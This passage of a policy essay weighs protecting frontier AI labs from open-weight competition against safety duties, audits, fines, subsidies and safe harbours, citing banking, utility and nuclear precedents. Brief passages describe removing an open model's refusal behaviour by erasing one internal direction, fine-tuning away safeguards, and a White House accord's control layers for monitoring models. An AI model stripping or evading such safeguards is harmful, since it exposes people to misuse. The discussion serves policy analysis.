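Moonshot may have done this for several reasons. Washington had accused it of distillation and was considering sanctions, and American business customers were under pressure to justify using Chinese models. It may also have wanted to avoid helping criminals. If sanctions were the main worry, we should see other Chinese developers facing the same threat start to remove similar data, and Moonshot lose interest if the threat fades. If Moonshot was worried about misuse, we should see it extend the removal to biology whatever Washington does. A ban on business use would remove one of the commercial reasons, because Moonshot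 would have no American customers to reassure.

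## Protection tied to safety duties, and the alternatives

A government that protects frontier labs from open-weight competition could impose a safety duty in return, such as requiring each lab to devote a fixed share of its research computing to safety. It could also impose that duty without protecting the labs, or fund the safety work directly.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. On the earlier estimates, the company spends about $5 billion a quarter on research computing, and 6% of that, or $300 million, goes to safety. A generous shield would bring in another $1.7 billion a quarter. Suppose that Anthropic spends all the new money on computing, in the same proportions as now, and that the duty doubles safety's share of research computing to 12%.

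| Policy | Change in safety computing per quarter | Change in capabilities research per quarter | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shield alone | +$50 million | +$800 million | Customers |
| A shield with the duty | +$400 million | +$450 million | Customers |
| The duty without a shield | +$300 million | −$300 million | The lab |
| Direct payment for the same work | Up to +$300 million | None | Taxpayers |

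Adding protection from open-weight competition to the safety duty raises spending on safety computing by another $100 million and costs customers $1.7 billion. It also leaves spending on capabilities research about $750 million higher than under the duty alone. On these numbers, the protection reduces danger only if a dollar of safety work offsets the danger from more than about seven dollars of capabilities work.

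Protection could still be useful if labs accepted safety duties only in exchange for it, or obeyed because they feared losing it. But a ban on Chinese models protects every lab at once, so the government couldn't withdraw it only from a lab that cheated. A fine would be simpler. If skipping a duty freed $300 million worth of chips and inspectors caught one offence in ten, a fine above $3 billion would remove the expected gain.

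### How other industries combined protection with duties

Hellmann and colleagues wanted banks to have both capital rules and a ceiling on deposit interest. A capital rule lowers a bank's future profits because owners' money costs the bank more than deposits do. With less future profit to protect, the owners have less reason to avoid gambles the rule doesn't catch. The ceiling gives some of that profit back. A safety duty could have the same side effect if it were expensive enough to threaten a lab's future. For Anthropic, though, $300 million a quarter is under 2% of revenue.

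From 1933, American regulators capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. Banks obeyed because examiners inspected their books, and a bank that lost its deposit insurance would soon lose its depositors. The ceilings failed when savers moved to money market funds, which were outside the rules and paid market rates. These funds grew from about $4 billion in 1977 to more than $200 billion in 1982, and in 1980 Congress voted to phase the ceilings out. A ban on Chinese models could fail in a similar way if American customers bought services from foreign companies that used those models.

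Electricity and telephone companies had a different bargain. Each had a local monopoly, and in return a regulator limited its profit to a percentage of the capital it had invested. Averch and Johnson showed in 1962 that this distorts what a company spends money on. Let K be its capital and L its labour, costing r and w per unit, and let R be its revenue. The company maximises R − wL − rK but must keep (R − wL)/K at or below the allowed return, s. If s is higher than r and the limit binds, the company's best choice satisfies:

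(extra output from one more unit of capital) / (extra output from one more unit of labour) = (r − α)/w

Here α is positive. Without the limit the ratio would be r/w, so the regulated company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is and uses too much of it. If capital costs 6% a year and the regulator allows a return of 8%, each extra $1 billion of equipment lets the owners keep another $20 million a year, while spending another $1 billion on staff earns them nothing more.

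Capping protected labs' profits this way would encourage them to build data centres rather than hire safety staff or delay a release. This bias towards capital spending can sometimes benefit people outside the company. Fowlie found in 2010 that when coal plants in the eastern United States had to cut nitrogen oxide pollution, plants with regulated prices were more likely to install costly pollution controls than plants in competitive markets. But unlike those controls, which have only one use, a data centre built for safety tests can also train the next model.

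The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them in front of one another, and the industry's insurer charges plants with poor grades more. The companies also share liability under the Price-Anderson Act. If the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's insurance, every operator in the country can owe about $160 million per reactor. In return, the Act protects the industry by capping its total liability at roughly $16 billion.

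Rees, in his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought that embarrassment among peers mattered a great deal but worked because a government regulator backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. The company's leaders left only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, and after INPO sent the board a scathing assessment.

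Most of these companies had local monopolies and regulated prices when they founded INPO, so they could pass safety costs on to customers and had little reason to hide lessons from each other. But the inspections, the shared liability and the regulator all survived the deregulation that Hausman studied, and safety got no worse, so the duties probably did more for safety than the protection did. AI labs would find it harder to share lessons, because what one lab learns from a failed test may help another build a stronger model.

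### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence resembles INPO without a regulator behind it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
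2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The Accord has no penalties and creates no legal requirements, although its text allows that Congress might later turn the steps into law. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early December a White House task force met the six companies and set a deadline for appointing an outside auditor (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the date as 31 December and reports January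 deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

Promises without penalties did badly in the chemical industry. After a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspections or sanctions. In 2000, King and Lenox found that participating companies improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. In 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants and estimated that participation raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. The Accord's outside auditors should make it harder for a company to sign and then do nothing.

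However, a lab that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because otherwise careless ones will undercut those who do the work properly. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, supports this. In the experiment, reported by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in 2013, a random group of factories was instead assigned auditors who were paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

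Even honest audits would leave labs free to race. Gan represents the Accord in his racing model by requiring three labs to devote a larger share of their computing power to safety.

| Share for safety | Share the labs choose for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule also sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

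The labs speed up because, with more safety work, each month of delay reduces the risk by less. Gan's formulas imply that if the labs had kept capabilities research at 50%, a 25% safety share would have lowered the risk to about 46%. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of that reduction.

In the last row, research uses every chip, leaving none for customers. No real lab could afford that, so labs would probably speed up less than the table shows. On the other hand, the Accord doesn't require a 25% share, or any share. If its audits only made safety research 25% more productive, the risk in Gan's model would fall to 66%.

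### Duties on open and closed developers

Congress could penalize labs for neglecting safety without protecting them from open-weight competition. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company also endorsed a proposal for outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A Senate draft would go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. But it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it would add to labs' duties only where it required more than the states do.

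A law's effect on competition depends on whom it covers. In August the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). This exemption puts closed labs at a disadvantage that testing both kinds of model would remove.

Applying the same test to open and closed models may not be enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models should trigger precautions at lower levels of capability, because the developer cannot monitor or restrict them after release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu, which would have to follow such a rule itself. A reasonable test would examine open models without their safeguards, as OpenAI did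 with gpt-oss. Some open models would then fail where equally capable closed models passed, and the labs would face less competition. The reduced competition would be a side effect of preventing a real danger, provided that testers also considered how easily someone could steal a closed model's weights.

American law can't make Moonshot submit a model for testing before publishing it in China. It could only stop American cloud companies from hosting untested models.

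For ordinary accidents, governments could rely more on fines. In Tsoy's model, a fine raises b, the cost of accidents to a firm that uses a lab's AI. With β at 1, doubling b raises the firm's chosen safety level by 41% if its sales don't change much. Audits raise the expected fine by catching more accidents, so catching one in five instead of one in ten has the same effect as doubling the fine. A minimum safety level also increases investment in the model, but a very strict one cuts profits and could drive the lab out of the market. For a catastrophe, a fine would come too late and might exceed what the lab is worth, so governments would need to test models before release.

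### Paying for safety work

Subsidies can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on their size and who gets them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them win. In their model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. A smaller subsidy usually reduces the danger if it goes to a developer much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increases it if the developer is only somewhat more worried. A government would therefore have to judge how much more careful one lab is than the others, which is harder than picking the most careful.

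These subsidies make computing cheaper for any purpose, so they resemble the extra profit from protection from competition more than a payment for safety. Among equally matched developers, cheaper computing makes the race safer only if safety gains more from extra scale than performance does, and there is no evidence of this in the labs' recent record.

Paying only for safety work avoids that problem but creates others. If a lab would have done a third of the work anyway, a $300 million payment buys only $200 million of new work, and the lab can spend the other $100 million on capabilities. It could also relabel product research as safety work. Governments can reduce both problems by paying for results, for example by rewarding anyone who finds a way past a model's safeguards.

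*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes a much larger payment of this kind. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set criteria for safety and performance, and would pay only after the models were delivered. Frontier labs would then face more competition from open-weight models, and those models would have better safeguards. But the performance criteria would also reward capability, so the safety criteria would have to be demanding.

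### The regulatory-capture objection

Safety rules can protect established companies even if nobody intends them to. Sacks accuses Amodei of wanting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and warns that a "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting in long queues like those at the DMV, the office where Americans get driving licences. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs.

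Exemptions matter because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a company with $100 million in revenue. An exemption spares the small company this cost entirely, but does nothing for a developer like Moonshot, whose best models are close to the frontier.

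Kahn replies that other industries remain competitive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out. Kahn concedes that Russell's point is less true since California passed a law on frontier AI, and that large restaurant chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison shows that rules and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer to AI. It is fairly concentrated, though he doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

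Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to a shield with safety duties than to safety duties alone. An official who could end a shield worth $6.8 billion a year to one company would attract intense lobbying, and might hesitate to enforce the duties if doing so made the protected labs look unsafe. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate commission. A government that adopts a shield should likewise give safety enforcement to a different agency from the one that manages trade protection.

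### Safety research that needs open weights

Protecting the labs could also reduce safety work done elsewhere, and that reduction wouldn't appear in the labs' accounts. Some research on how models work requires direct access to their weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, and a paid interface doesn't provide that access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

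In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they erased that direction, the models stopped refusing. Nobody outside the labs could have done this with closed models. The finding helps researchers understand why safeguards are fragile, but it also gives attackers an easy way to remove them.

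The damage to research would depend on how the labs were protected. A ban on business use might leave universities free to download Chinese models, but liability for hosts would discourage cloud companies from running them, and many academics rent their chips from those companies. Chip controls would only delay the next Chinese models. Without any Chinese models, researchers could still use American ones such as Ergo, though these are about three months further behind the frontier than the Chinese ones.

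Labs could make up part of the loss by letting outsiders study their weights on the labs' own computers, and a government could make that a condition of protection. But the lab would still control access, so it could turn away a critic or, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, remove findings that might help competitors.

Despite these benefits, open-weight models have weak safeguards. Users can switch off filters that run alongside the model, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when a business trains a model on its own harmless data, and developers can't force anyone to install a repaired version.

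Better protection need not be expensive. The filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Open developers have little commercial reason to do even that, because they earn nothing from most downloads and the victims of misuse aren't their customers. Hedlin adds that some struggle to raise money. Moonshot removed hacking material anyway, but it is only one company and was under threat of sanctions, so its decision is weak evidence that others will do the same.

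### Safe harbours

A safe harbour could give open developers a reason to improve their safeguards by protecting them from lawsuits over misuse if they had taken specified precautions, such as filtering their training data and trying to break their own safeguards before release. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have ended the original developer's responsibility for a modified model once someone else had spent $10 million on the changes. Removing a model's safeguards can cost a few thousand dollars, so developers would have remained responsible for the most likely kind of misuse. A safe harbour that protected developers from liability for such cheap changes without requiring precautions would remove their reason to prevent them.

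Closed labs want a different safe harbour, from competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter labs from testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Permission to do these things could raise safety spending at almost no public cost. But a joint pause also restricts output, which is what cartels do to raise prices. Combining this permission with protection from open-weight competition would be risky, because customers would have no open alternative if the labs abused the permission.

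Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting labs cooperate on safety and against distillation if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Researchers would get strong American models to study, and the labs would face more competition from open models. The labs might refuse, since they already withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation. Evaluators under pressure to keep to the schedule might also approve an unsafe model, which nobody could withdraw after its release.
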